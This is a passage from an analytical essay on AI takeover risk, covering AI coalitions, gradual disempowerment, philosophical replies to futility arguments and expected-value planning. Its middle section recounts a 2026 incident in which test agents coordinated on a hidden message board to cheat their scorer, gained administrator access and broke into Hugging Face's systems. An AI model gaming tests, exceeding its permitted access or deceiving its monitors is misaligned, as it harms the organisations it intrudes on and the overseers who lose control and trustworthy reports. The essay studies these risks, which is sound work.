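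Yudkowsky has argued that rival AI systems would more likely cooperate with each other and leave humans out than protect humanity by keeping one another in check, as some people hope. Superintelligences might be able to verify each other's promises by examining each other's code, but people couldn't follow the code and would have little to offer in return. Twenty AI systems with twenty different goals might then divide the world among themselves. This argument is important for premise 3a because it implies that AI systems expected to balance each other's power could instead form a coalition against people.

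Matthew Barnett, who co-wrote the Mechanize essay on technological inevitability, replies that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees. AI systems cannot currently merge into a single agent, and he sees no reason to expect that ability to appear all at once. If it grows gradually, people will see power concentrating in groups of AI systems and can pull back before the harm becomes extreme. He expects that when people hand over control, AI systems will be only modestly better than people at coordinating. He also thinks that systems of law and trade tend to survive among agents of unequal strength, because agents usually lose less by working within the law than by going to war.

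AI systems could still eventually act as one even if they grow gradually. Gradual growth gives people time, but that time helps only if they notice what is happening and are willing to give up something valuable to stop it. Barnett's reply is therefore a strong objection to scenarios where a takeover comes without warning, and a weaker one to scenarios where people could have seen it coming but had good commercial reasons to ignore it.

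### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control even if no AI ever tried to take it. It argues that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, going on strike and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Kulveit and colleagues think most people underestimate how much this dependence matters because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state without it.

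A customer can buy a cup of coffee because thousands of farmers, drivers and baristas work to earn money. The customer has money because she can do useful work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to workers for over a century. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved into other work. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could be different because it may also be better than people at the new jobs.

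If AI did most of the work, people could still coordinate, but they would have less to bargain with. A strike has little effect on a company that doesn't need the strikers, and neither does a boycott if consumers control only a small part of total spending. A government that collects its taxes from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. AI could also make the government better at influencing or controlling its citizens.

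People could lose influence in this way without becoming poorer. If workers' share of income fell from 60% to 6% while the economy grew to ten times its size, they would earn the same amount as before. Kulveit and colleagues call this falling share relative disempowerment, and say governments could keep people comfortable for some time by redistributing profits. In their more extreme case, absolute disempowerment, AI businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

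The process could continue even if most people disliked it. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to one that lets AI decide faster, so even managers who would prefer to wait have a reason to hand decisions to AI. Governments could set rules for everyone, but companies that profit from AI can use their money to influence governments and public opinion. The resulting policies increase their profits, which they can spend on more influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't be enough.

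Grace's accounting would largely miss this danger because it counts thinking that people direct as thinking on the human side. Here, people direct AI systems towards profit or national power and lose influence as a result. Gradual disempowerment also doesn't require premise 2, at least in its original form, since no AI needs to have values of its own.

The main weakness of the account is its treatment of resistance. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of this kind show society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that could reduce it. He says people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back. His precedents include the Luddites (English textile workers who smashed power looms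 in 1811 and 1812) and the American screenwriters who demanded protection from AI during their 2023 strike. Workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the textile workers were.

Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has a strong tradition of protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the Chinese economy, and the United States regulates AI lightly. These differences make a single worldwide decline less likely. If one region lost control, others might see the damage and change course.

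The critique shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed. Jedlička himself says the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects AI to create supporters, since people whose jobs depend on AI companies would have reason to defend those companies. Kulveit and colleagues briefly consider a revolt and suppose that security forces equipped with AI would contain it. A region that restricted AI might also fall behind one that didn't, just as a cautious company might.

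Much therefore depends on when people resist. A strike is a serious threat while workers still produce most of a country's output, but once AI has replaced them, it can only express their opposition. Workers have the most power before they suffer the worst effects, when many may still doubt that they need to use it.

### Is intelligence the same as power?

Both routes assume that greater intelligence leads to greater power, and Grace gives several reasons to doubt this. For example, a Stone Age genius may spend a whole day getting a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in the United States today can order drinks from across the ocean. The modern person's advantage has little to do with their own intelligence and comes instead from knowledge that earlier people accumulated, and from banks, shipping and the internet, which let strangers work together.

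An AI somewhat cleverer than any human would face similar limits on its own. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She expects that a single slightly superhuman AI would speed up such a project but could not replace it.

Several of her other arguments concern the conditions under which AI systems would work:

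- People may not give AI systems legal rights, property or wages, and then whatever the systems earn goes to their owners.
- An employer who cannot tell whether an AI is trustworthy has a reason to hire a person instead, even if the AI is better at the job.
- People with good AI tools may be nearly as capable as independent AI agents, especially at large, slow tasks such as scientific research.
- Some tasks leave little room for improvement. An AI cannot do better than perfect play at noughts and crosses, and it may not be able to forecast the weather much further ahead than people can.

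These are good arguments against a rapid takeover by one moderately superhuman system, which is how Grace mostly uses them. They are weaker against premise 3a as a whole. An AI that can run a hundred thousand copies of itself could staff its own Manhattan Project. Grace thinks AI systems would probably be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's accumulated knowledge, the abilities that made Bob more powerful than Alice. And a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts has already exceeded the advantage people get from human society, at least on problems that people can solve by thinking.

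According to Columbia University, Weyl says superintelligence already exists in the form of markets, democracies, corporations and religious communities. Bostrom's definition excludes such groups, but they achieve the same things whatever we call them. A market, for example, uses information from millions of people, most of whom never meet. If AI makes these institutions better at combining what people know, a future AI would have to compete with people and their AI systems together.

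Weyl wants to build systems that help large groups understand one another. His example is a platform in Taiwan that sorts users by viewpoint and displays the posts on which opposing groups agree. Such tools might repair the common knowledge that propaganda destroys. But his own account of propaganda shows that a highly intelligent institution can still be easy to disrupt. Calling markets and democracies superintelligent therefore doesn't establish that they could resist a hostile AI.

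Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) recommend examining each step of a predicted catastrophe separately in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. An AI that pursued such a catastrophe on its own might need autonomy, access to the outside world and the ability to keep operating, and human safeguards would have to fail. Evidence for one step isn't automatically evidence for the next. They describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control. A widening gap doesn't prove that control has failed, because people may have started with a large margin of safety. Even a gap that isn't growing may already be too wide.

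### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation, and accidentally gave some of them impossible tasks. Three researchers from the AI-testing nonprofit METR and the safety group Redwood Research later investigated. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate on an improvised message board (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). More than 50 agents joined within a few hours of the first message, and by 13 July the agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files.

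The agents organised the work on the board, most of which went into finding a way to cheat on the tests. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others accepted its assignments and divided them among further agents. The agents developed signals for claiming a task, pausing work or vetoing an action. Some risked failing their own tests by running experiments to get information for the rest. Together they reached milestones that Wijk and colleagues believe no agent could have reached alone.

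The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined, the vast majority of those then using the board. OpenAI reports that the agents accessed parts of Hugging Face's live computer systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

This is some of the best evidence that AI systems can coordinate on a large scale without human direction. Grace argued that an AI would lack the benefits of belonging to a society, but these agents created something like one in a few days. David Rein of METR, who didn't take part in the investigation, called it a "complex mini-society of AIs", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

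However, the agents had an unusually easy coordination problem. Those with impossible tasks all needed a general method of cheating, and nearly all the activity came from two models. Their cooperation is therefore little evidence of whether AI systems with twenty different goals would form a coalition, as Yudkowsky expects. Within hours, the agents had also worked out how to produce the answers to their tests, but they shared a mistaken belief that the scoring system would check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could simply have submitted the answers. Much of the work of hundreds of agents, including the attack, went into getting around a check that didn't exist. Because they shared the same mistake, having so many agents did little to make them more accurate on this question.

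The agents don't appear to have sought power either. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried hard to deceive the automated scorer. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Premise 3a doesn't require malice, and people at Hugging Face had to deal with the intrusion whatever the agents intended. But agents trying to pass a test had no reason to hide for months or to protect themselves from being switched off.

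The human response was slow at first. Barnett expects AI coordination to grow gradually and visibly, and it did grow gradually. According to OpenAI, agents were leaving requests for one another in May, and a team at the company noticed them around the end of that month. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents using an improvised message board during a test, and the staff on duty advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system. It took the system offline, made repairs and resumed the tests two days later. The leaders responsible for such incidents didn't yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

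OpenAI hadn't recognised the attack by the time activity fell. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. A new alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, and the two companies compared findings on 20 July. The login details that OpenAI's agents had collected matched those that Hugging Face knew an attacker had taken.

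After that, people acted quickly. On 20 July OpenAI stopped the tests, closed the channels the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of models most responsible, but on 29 July it found one more version still running. It later slowed some of its research. The agents couldn't prevent any of this because they ran on computers OpenAI controlled.

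OpenAI adds that the tests lacked safeguards that protect its public products. It later ran similar tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, and reports that the tendency to break into computer systems could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the safeguards help only where they are in use.

The incident therefore supports some parts of premise 3a and contradicts others. Hundreds of agents coordinated, got out of a closed environment and broke into another organisation before the people responsible understood what was happening. But they didn't secure computers of their own or resist a shutdown, both of which Karnofsky's scenario requires. Mother Jones reports that Cotra, one of the investigators, nevertheless wrote that compared with incidents six months earlier, this felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". That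 is a personal judgement, and it depends on how hard the remaining steps are. The remaining distance could be short if the main thing missing was a motive, or long if secure computers and lasting human allies are much harder to get than access to a company's systems.

The investigators also needed AI to find out what had happened, because they had more than a thousand very long records to read. They gave much of the work to AI agents and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident that they would have. Hjalmar Wijk said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often accepted the rogue agents' reasoning. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to the period around the attack and allowed the researchers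 into its offices for only six days.

Greenblatt had no strong reason to think the AI agents helping him would sabotage the investigation, but he expects this will probably change. If it does, people could still own all the computers and have the legal right to switch them off, but be unable to tell when they should.

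## If a takeover is coming, is it pointless to act well now?

Acting well now would be pointless only if it could neither make a takeover less likely nor improve anything beforehand. If a takeover is merely likely, a joint decision that lowers its chance by a few percentage points can be worth considerable effort. If it is certain, the years before it can still go well or badly for the people living through them. But a certain takeover would make much of what people now do together pointless, especially projects that take decades to bring benefits.

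### The idle argument

The step from "it will happen" to "nothing we do matters" is old. In *De Fato* (44 BC, translated by H. Rackham in 1942), Cicero applies it to a sick person deciding whether to call a doctor. On this reasoning, you are fated either to recover, in which case you will do so whether or not you call a doctor, or not to recover, in which case a doctor won't help. So there is no point in calling one. Greek philosophers called this the *argos logos*, or lazy argument, because anyone who accepted it would never do anything. Cicero notes that the argument can also be made without fate, by starting from the claim that "you will recover" has always been either true or false.

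A crude version of the futility argument replaces the illness with a takeover and the doctor with a treaty: either a takeover will happen or it won't, so signing the treaty is pointless.

The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed in fate, but he argued that it doesn't always make action pointless. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is fated to die on a particular day, that is a simple fact, and he will die then whatever he does. But Laius can't be fated to have a son, Oedipus, whether or not he sleeps with a woman, and Milo can't be fated to wrestle at Olympia whether or not he has an opponent. These facts are complex because fate includes the means as well as the result. Rackham translates Chrysippus's word for them as "condestinate". A patient who is fated to recover through treatment is also fated to call the doctor.

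In *Against Celsus*, a third-century work of Christian theology, Origen parodied the idle argument by saying that a man who wants children needn't have sex, since he is fated either to have them or not to. He also discussed the oracle that warned Laius not to father a son, because the son would kill him. Origen took this as a conditional warning, since an oracle wouldn't tell a man to avoid something he couldn't avoid. He also denied that a prediction causes what it predicts, arguing that a prophet foretells an event because it will happen, and that it would have happened without the prophecy.

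Both replies apply to forecasts of an AI takeover. A forecaster could correctly predict a takeover in year five even though a treaty that governments rejected in year two would have prevented it. Many warnings about AI are also conditional, like the one to Laius. For example, Yudkowsky and his co-authors described what would happen if people built a powerful AI without first solving certain problems.

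But Chrysippus showed only that some outcomes depend on what people do, not that all of them do. If no doctor can treat the illness, it is no logical mistake to say that calling one is useless. Premise 3b puts takeover in the same class as the day of Socrates's death. People can defend that premise with evidence, as the Mechanize essay does with its cases of simultaneous invention, but it doesn't follow merely from the fact that the future will turn out one way or the other.

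An AI takeover requires someone to build the AI, but not any particular company, just as Milo needs an opponent to wrestle but not any particular one. If one company stops building powerful AI, a rival may carry on, so the company could be right that its own restraint would change little. But if every capable company kept an agreement to stop, nobody would be left to build it. A joint decision may therefore make a difference even when no member of the group could make a difference alone.

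Carneades, who led the sceptical school at Athens, was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He thought that if earlier causes settle everything, including whether you call the doctor, then nothing is in your power. He was sure that some things are, so he concluded that fate doesn't govern everything. Philosophers still disagree about this, and *On the 'standard' argument for fatalism* (1995) reports that some were still discussing the idle argument itself. A government doesn't have to settle the matter before it acts. It doesn't yet know whether it will sign the treaty, and to decide, it needs to know whether a takeover is less likely with the treaty than without it.

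### The same mistake with numbers

The idle argument is more tempting in a table. Suppose a future without a takeover is worth 100, a future with one is worth 0, and coordinating to prevent a takeover subtracts 5 from either value.

| | Takeover | No takeover |
|---|---|---|
| People coordinate | −5 | 95 |
| People don't coordinate | 0 | 100 |

In every column, people are better off by 5 if they don't coordinate. Decision theorists call an option that does better in every case dominant, and choosing it is often sensible. But comparing the options column by column works only if the choice doesn't change the chance of each column. Someone who pays an astrologer to bring good weather loses the fee whether or not it rains, and it is better not to pay because the astrologer has no effect on the weather. Someone who pays a doctor also loses the fee whether or not they recover, but paying can still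 make sense because the doctor affects their chance of recovery.

Suppose the chance of a takeover is 60% if people don't coordinate and 50% if they do. Without coordination, the future is worth 40 on average (40% of 100). With coordination, it is worth 45 (50% of 100, minus the 5 lost by coordinating). Coordinating is better, even though it looked worse in both columns.

Each percentage point off the chance of takeover is worth 1, so coordination that sacrifices 5 is worthwhile if it lowers the chance by more than 5 points, whatever the starting chance. Going from 95% to 85% is worth as much as going from 60% to 50%. Someone who thinks humanity will probably lose therefore has as much reason to support a given reduction as someone more hopeful, though the pessimist may doubt that a reduction of that size is possible.

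The 5-point threshold comes from dividing the value given up to coordinate by the difference in value between the two futures. If life after a takeover were worth 40 instead of 0, the difference would be only 60, and coordination would have to cut the chance of a takeover by more than 8.3 points. If the future without a takeover were worth 10,000, a cut of a twentieth of a point would be enough. People who agree about the odds may therefore disagree about whether to coordinate because they value the two futures differently.

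A better table would list what happens under each choice. The same figures fit the following three cases.

| Case | Chance | Value if people coordinate | Value if they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover either way | 50% | −5 | 0 |
| No takeover either way | 40% | 95 | 100 |
| Takeover only if people don't coordinate | 10% | 95 | 0 |

Coordinating loses 5 in 90% of cases and gains 95 in the other 10%, for an average gain of 5. The original table left out the 10% of cases in which the effort decides the outcome.

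Those cases may be hard to recognise even afterwards, because a worthwhile effort would usually look wasted. If a takeover happens, the effort will obviously have failed. If no takeover happens, people can't easily tell whether coordination prevented it or it was never going to happen, and critics could reasonably say the effort was probably unnecessary.

Coordination could also cause a takeover, for instance by driving research into secret laboratories with weaker safeguards after a treaty. If it prevented a takeover in 10% of cases and caused one in another 6%, it would reduce the overall risk by only 4 percentage points, which is less than the reduction needed.

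The futility argument passes this test if coordination doesn't change the chance of takeover. If that chance is 60% either way, coordinating is worth 35 and not coordinating is worth 40, so people shouldn't coordinate. The argument also passes if coordination lowers the chance by less than 5 percentage points. Either could be true of a plan that is too weak, starts too late or aims at the wrong thing. To show that joint decisions are pointless in general, someone would have to show that no available plan would do better.

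Even then, the tables leave out the value of living well before a takeover. They count coordination itself only as a drawback and give every future with a takeover the same value.

### If takeover were certain

Suppose a takeover will happen in exactly five years, and nobody can change the date or what the AI wants. Then *A*, a good plan's advantage after the takeover, is zero. The weak interim reply is that *B*, the plan's advantage before the takeover, still counts.

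*B* could be large. About 8 billion people living for five years is 40 billion person-years. If better joint decisions raised average wellbeing by 1% for those five years, the gain would equal 400 million years of life at the previous average, or 5 million lives of eighty years. That is about eighteen days per person. This calculation assumes that wellbeing can be measured and added up across people, which some philosophers doubt. It also treats a slight improvement for everyone as equal to a large one for a few, although many people would rather help those who are suffering most.

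A defender of premise 4 could reply that 400 million person-years is tiny compared with the future humanity is about to lose. That may be true, but on these assumptions humanity loses that future whatever anyone does, so the loss gives nobody a reason to prefer one plan to another. Similarly, the benefit of pain relief is small compared with the decades of life a fatal illness takes, but doctors still prescribe it because withholding it would not restore them.

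Premise 4 also makes it hard to explain why lasting effects matter. Suppose someone says that vaccinating a child is worthwhile only because she may live to be seventy. Her life at sixty must then matter either in itself or because of what follows. If it matters only because of what follows, the same question arises about whatever follows, without end. If it matters in itself, her life at six does too. It is therefore unreasonable to hold that three good years are worth nothing, even if sixty are worth more.

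The assumption of a fixed date is also easy to overlook. Someone who is sure that a takeover will come eventually might still be able to postpone it. A one-year delay would give 8 billion people another year of life under human control, which is twenty times the gain from the 1% improvement.

### Lewis on the atomic bomb

People faced a similar question after 1945. In *On Living in an Atomic Age*, Lewis (1948) argued that the atomic bomb had added one more chance of early death to a world already full of them, where everyone was going to die anyway. He wrote that people should first pull themselves together, and that if the bomb was coming, they should be "doing sensible and human things" when it came, such as working, teaching, bathing the children or playing darts with friends, rather than huddling together in fear. An online forum has since reposted the essay for people worried about AI.

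Lewis expected readers to object that they feared the end of civilisation, not just their own deaths. He replied that civilisation would end with or without the bomb, because the Earth will not stay habitable and the universe is running down. His reply creates a difficulty for premise 4. If only permanent effects matter, no human decision has ever mattered, and a superintelligence would not change that. A defender of the premise who accepts that temporary effects can matter has to explain why a thousand years is long enough and five is not.

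Timing still matters, as Lewis accepted. He compared nature to a sinking ship and said that even passengers who knew it would eventually sink would care if the boiler might blow up now. One reader on the forum gave timing more weight, arguing that the bomb was much like other ways for a person to die, but that wiping out humanity thousands or millions of times sooner than would otherwise happen is a considerable difference.

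Lewis did not think ordinary pleasures were enough. He argued that if nature is all there is, love and music are only accidents of chemistry, and that people who keep this in mind cannot take serious pleasure in either. He thought defying an indifferent universe was nobler but had no better foundation, because the defiant person's values would be accidents too. He concluded that human beings come from somewhere beyond nature. Readers who reject that conclusion can still accept his opening advice, which depends only on the observation that people have always found things worth doing while knowing they would die.

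The advice suits someone who can't affect whether the bomb falls, but is less useful to a government that can. Lewis also wrote that survival was not worth having unless people could get it by honourable and merciful means, and that a nation determined to survive at any cost was especially likely to destroy itself.

### What loses its point without a future

Teaching is on Lewis's list of sensible things to do, but much of its point is what the pupils will do as adults. In his lectures *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Scheffler (2012) asked how far present activities depend on the lives other people will lead after one's own death, which he called "the afterlife". The lectures later became part of his book *Death and the Afterlife*.

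Scheffler asks his audience to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks most people would be deeply dismayed, even though they wouldn't live to see it, and many would lose interest in what they were doing. His main example is the search for a cure for cancer. Researchers may not expect to succeed for a long time, and the value of success lies in helping many people over many years. A project with either feature may seem pointless if the asteroid is coming, and Scheffler finds at least one of them in much scientific research, political activism, institutional reform and construction.

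The doomsday case involves the sudden deaths of everyone the audience loves, which alone could explain the dismay. Scheffler therefore adds a second case from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which no baby has been born for more than twenty-five years. Nobody dies early, but humanity will end when the people now alive have died. James's characters lose interest even in sex, food and music. Scheffler doesn't insist on every detail, but his "afterlife conjecture" is that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities and stop seeing reasons to pursue them.

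An obvious response is that people have no reason to pursue a goal they can't reach. Scheffler agrees, but he finds it more interesting that people readily pursue goals they won't live to see achieved. Cancer researchers carry on knowing that they may die before anyone finds a cure, but the prospect of everyone else dying would stop them. He concludes that, in some respects, the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival.

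If Scheffler is right, knowing that humanity was ending might lower wellbeing by much more than the 1% gain from better joint decisions that the weak interim reply assumed in calculating 400 million person-years. Even a large drop wouldn't establish premise 4. Scheffler says only that many activities would lose value in people's eyes, and he thinks personal comfort and pleasure would be the least affected. A population in despair would also have more need of relief.

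Scheffler's evidence is, as he admits, a guess about how people would react, and nobody can run an experiment to check it. Perhaps James's characters despair because they grew up expecting humanity to continue, and people who had always known they would be the last generation would be used to the idea. Scheffler finds this implausible and suspects that such people would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

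Scheffler's asteroid strikes after a person has lived a full life, whereas a takeover in five years could cut short the lives of most people now living. But a takeover is a loss of control and need not mean extinction. If people went on living and having children under an AI's rule, novelists would still have readers and cancer patients would still want a cure. Someone certain of a takeover but not of extinction therefore has less reason for the despair Scheffler describes.

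### How people should react

Scheffler mostly describes how people would react. Timmerman, in *Doomsday Needn’t Be So Bad*, asks how they ought to react, and he is more optimistic. He imagines Alice, an artist carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. Nobody may photograph it, and it will melt by dawn. While she is working, she learns that humanity has become infertile. On Scheffler's account, she might now think her sculpture less valuable because the tradition of sculpting will die out. Timmerman thinks this would be a mistake, because the same people will see the sculpture and enjoy it as much as she had expected. He accepts that reasonable people disagree.

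Most work, he argues, is more like Alice's than like cancer research, because the most common jobs mainly serve people who are already alive. People whose work did lose its point could switch to something else, and there would be more demand for therapists and career advisers. More families might adopt children who need homes. The philosopher Susan Wolf, in her reply to Scheffler, suggested that people might find solidarity in facing the end together. They could also stop making sacrifices for later generations, such as saving scarce resources, and use those resources themselves.

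Timmerman's most important example is the fight against global poverty, which keeps its value because the people it helps are alive now. He thinks moving even a fraction of the money spent on future generations to poverty relief would do significantly more good. If he is right, certainty about a takeover would make some joint decisions more worthwhile, because governments could redirect money from projects that no longer made sense.

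He doesn't claim anyone should be cheerful about it. In another of his examples, a family studies art for years before a trip to the Louvre, which burns down the night before their visit. They are rightly upset, but they fill the week with other outings and have a better holiday than the one they had planned. People can likewise grieve the loss of humanity's future and still find a great deal worth doing.

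This optimism depends on generous assumptions. Timmerman considers people who have many years left, live out their natural lives and mostly keep meeting their obligations. He grants that nothing could compensate them if society collapsed into violence. Five years leaves much less time to retrain, and a food bank can't help anyone if the drivers have stopped coming to work. Whether people would keep cooperating if they knew the end was coming is a separate problem.

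A takeover that killed everyone in year five would also reduce the value of one of his best examples, because a child saved in year two would gain only three years of life. Treating someone's pain for those three years would do as much good over that time as it would without a takeover. Fighting poverty would still be worthwhile, but the best way to do it would shift from preventing early deaths towards improving lives immediately.

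### Which joint decisions survive certainty

The table applies this to the world body and its fifty-year plan, assuming that a takeover in year five is certain and ends everything the plan achieves.

| Joint decision | What remains of its value |
|---|---|
| A ceasefire, food aid or pain relief this year | Nearly all the good it does over the five years |
| Vaccinating children in year two | Three years of life for each child saved, instead of perhaps seventy |
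| Running schools | Friendship, enjoyment and childcare, but little preparation for adult life |
| Holding fair trials | Nearly everything, if people deserve justice whatever comes later |
| A sea wall that opens at the end of year three and would last a century | Two years of protection out of a hundred |
| A power station that opens in year twelve | Nothing, apart from the wages of the people building it |
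| Research that might cure cancer in thirty years | Little beyond the satisfaction of discovery |
| Research on controlling AI | No protection, since by assumption it can't prevent the takeover |

If a takeover is coming, relieving present suffering keeps the most value because the benefit is immediate. Fairness still matters too, since convicting an innocent person shortly before a takeover would wrong that person even if no courts existed afterward. The futility argument is right about infrastructure and basic research, which would lose most of their value.

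The last row shows why it matters whether a takeover is certain or only likely. Someone who treats a likely takeover as certain will abandon work that might have prevented it, and will have no power station if the takeover never comes. If the chance of takeover by year five is 60%, the power station still has a 40% chance of being useful. Judged by averages, it is worth building if its benefits without a takeover would be more than two and a half times its cost.

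## How should people choose when takeover is likely but not certain?

When takeover is likely but not certain, people should compare plans by the difference each would make in every possible future, weighted by how probable that future is. This favours plans that bring benefits early and plans that lower the risk of takeover. Slow projects can still be worthwhile, because credible estimates of when AI capable of a takeover will arrive range from next year to the next century.

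### Weighing each future by its probability

The standard rule for choosing under uncertainty is to maximise expected utility. As *On expected utility* explains, this means multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and picking the action with the highest total. If a plan improves things by *d*₁ in a future with probability *p*₁, by *d*₂ in a future with probability *p*₂, and so on, its expected gain over doing nothing is *p*₁*d*₁ + *p*₂*d*₂ + …. A future in which the plan changes nothing adds zero, however probable it is. To avoid the dominance error, people have to sort the futures by what would happen under each choice.

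Suppose the world body thinks there is a 60% chance of takeover whatever it does, a 30% chance of no takeover whatever it does, and a 10% chance that better oversight of AI would determine whether takeover happens. It could fund pain relief now, a power station that opens in year twelve, or the oversight.

| Plan | Takeover either way (60%) | Oversight decides (10%) | No takeover either way (30%) | Average gain |
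|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pain relief | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Power station | 0 | 0 | 20 | 6 |
| Oversight | 0 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Power station and oversight | 0 | 120 | 20 | 18 |

Futures in which takeover is unavoidable don't affect the choice between the power station and the oversight, because neither does any good in them. Funding both is worth 18, more than the sum of their separate values, 6 and 10, because oversight adds futures in which somebody can use the power station. Long-term planning and preventing a takeover therefore compete less than they seem to.

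Ignoring the hopeless futures is a mistake when a plan requires giving something up in all of them. If oversight meant giving up 12 in every future, it wouldn't be worth its average gain of 10. But someone who considered only the 40% of futures that aren't hopeless would put the chance that oversight decides the outcome at a quarter instead of a tenth, estimate its average gain at 25, and choose it.

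### How long would a new institution last?

The hazard rate, *h*, is the probability that takeover occurs in a given year if it has not occurred before. Suppose it is the same every year and an institution takes three years to build. The institution opens only if those three years pass without a takeover, which has probability (1−*h*)³. Once open, it is certain to be used for a first year (counting the year of a takeover as a full year), and will be used for a second with probability 1−*h*, a third with probability (1−*h*)², and so on. These probabilities add up to 1/*h*, so the expected period of use is (1−*h*)³/*h* years. That is about 17 years if the hazard rate is 5% a year, but only 2.6 years if it is 20%.

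| Time to build | Expected use at *h* = 2% | At *h* = 5% | At *h* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready now | 50 years | 20 years | 5 years |
| 3 years | 47 years | 17 years | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 41 years | 12 years | 0.5 years |

The formula assumes that only a takeover would close the institution. If it would close after thirty years anyway, the 17 years fall to 13.5, and the 2.6 years hardly change.

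A plan that takes ten years to start must do 1.7 times as much good per year to match one that starts now if the annual risk of takeover is 5%, and 9.3 times as much if the risk is 20%. At the higher risk, governments would usually do better to give an existing agency new duties than to create another one, and to open large projects in stages.

Plans that lower the hazard rate also give everyone more time before a takeover, which means all the other institutions can be used for longer. If a treaty takes three years to negotiate and then halves a 20% annual hazard, the expected time until a takeover rises from 5 years to about 7.6.

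A temporary fix achieves less. If the risk of takeover is the same every year, removing all of it for one year adds exactly one year to the expected time people stay in control, because the risk returns the next year. If there were a 20% risk this year and people who avoided it would keep control for a thousand years, removing that risk would add 200 years. The value of preventing a takeover this year depends heavily on whether the danger will pass.

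### Timeline forecasts

There have been no past takeovers from which to measure the hazard rate, so people have to estimate when sufficiently capable AI will arrive and how likely it would then be to take over. In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Toby Ord compares several forecasts of when such AI will arrive.

| Forecaster | What they are forecasting | When |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic (early 2025) | AI resembling a new country of highly intelligent people | Possibly 2026 or 2027, almost certainly by 2030 |
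| Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the scenario *AI 2027* | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, with an 80% range from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford | AI able to take over if its goals were wrong, and doubling the pace of science | Median 2038, with an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away |
| Ege Erdil, co-author of the Mechanize essay | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |

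If the yearly chance of arrival were constant, it would be about 16% on Kokotajlo's median forecast, just under 6% on Ord's and under 4% on Erdil's. The forecasts concern different events, so these figures are only roughly comparable. If only half of such arrivals led to a takeover, the yearly chance of takeover would be about half as high.

The yearly chance of such an AI emerging is also unlikely to stay constant. At 16% a year, there would be less than a 2% chance of reaching 2050 without one, but Kokotajlo puts that chance at 10% or more. His forecast makes sense if a long wait would suggest that some part of the problem is harder than it looked.

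Ord argues that when well-informed experts disagree this much, a planner should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. For the three-year institution, suppose hazards of 5% and 20% are equally likely to be correct. Its expected use is then the average of 17.1 and 2.6 years, or 9.9 years. Using the average hazard of 12.5% gives only 5.4 years, which is wrong because it leaves out how long the institution would last if the lower figure is right. About 87% of the expected use comes from that case. People who suspect that the hazard is high may therefore still have good reason to build things that last.

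Planners who are uncertain about timing should prepare for a range of dates, not just the one that suits them. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord imagines a town near a volcano, where some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town needs an evacuation plan in case the first group is right, but it should also start building earthworks to divert the lava, because they would not be finished in time if the town waited.

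### Quick projects and slow ones

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) argued that some kinds of work are more valuable early, including choosing a direction, improving one's own abilities and bringing in more people. For example, someone who joins a field in its first year can train others by its fourth. He recommended doing more of this work over the following decade, which has now passed.

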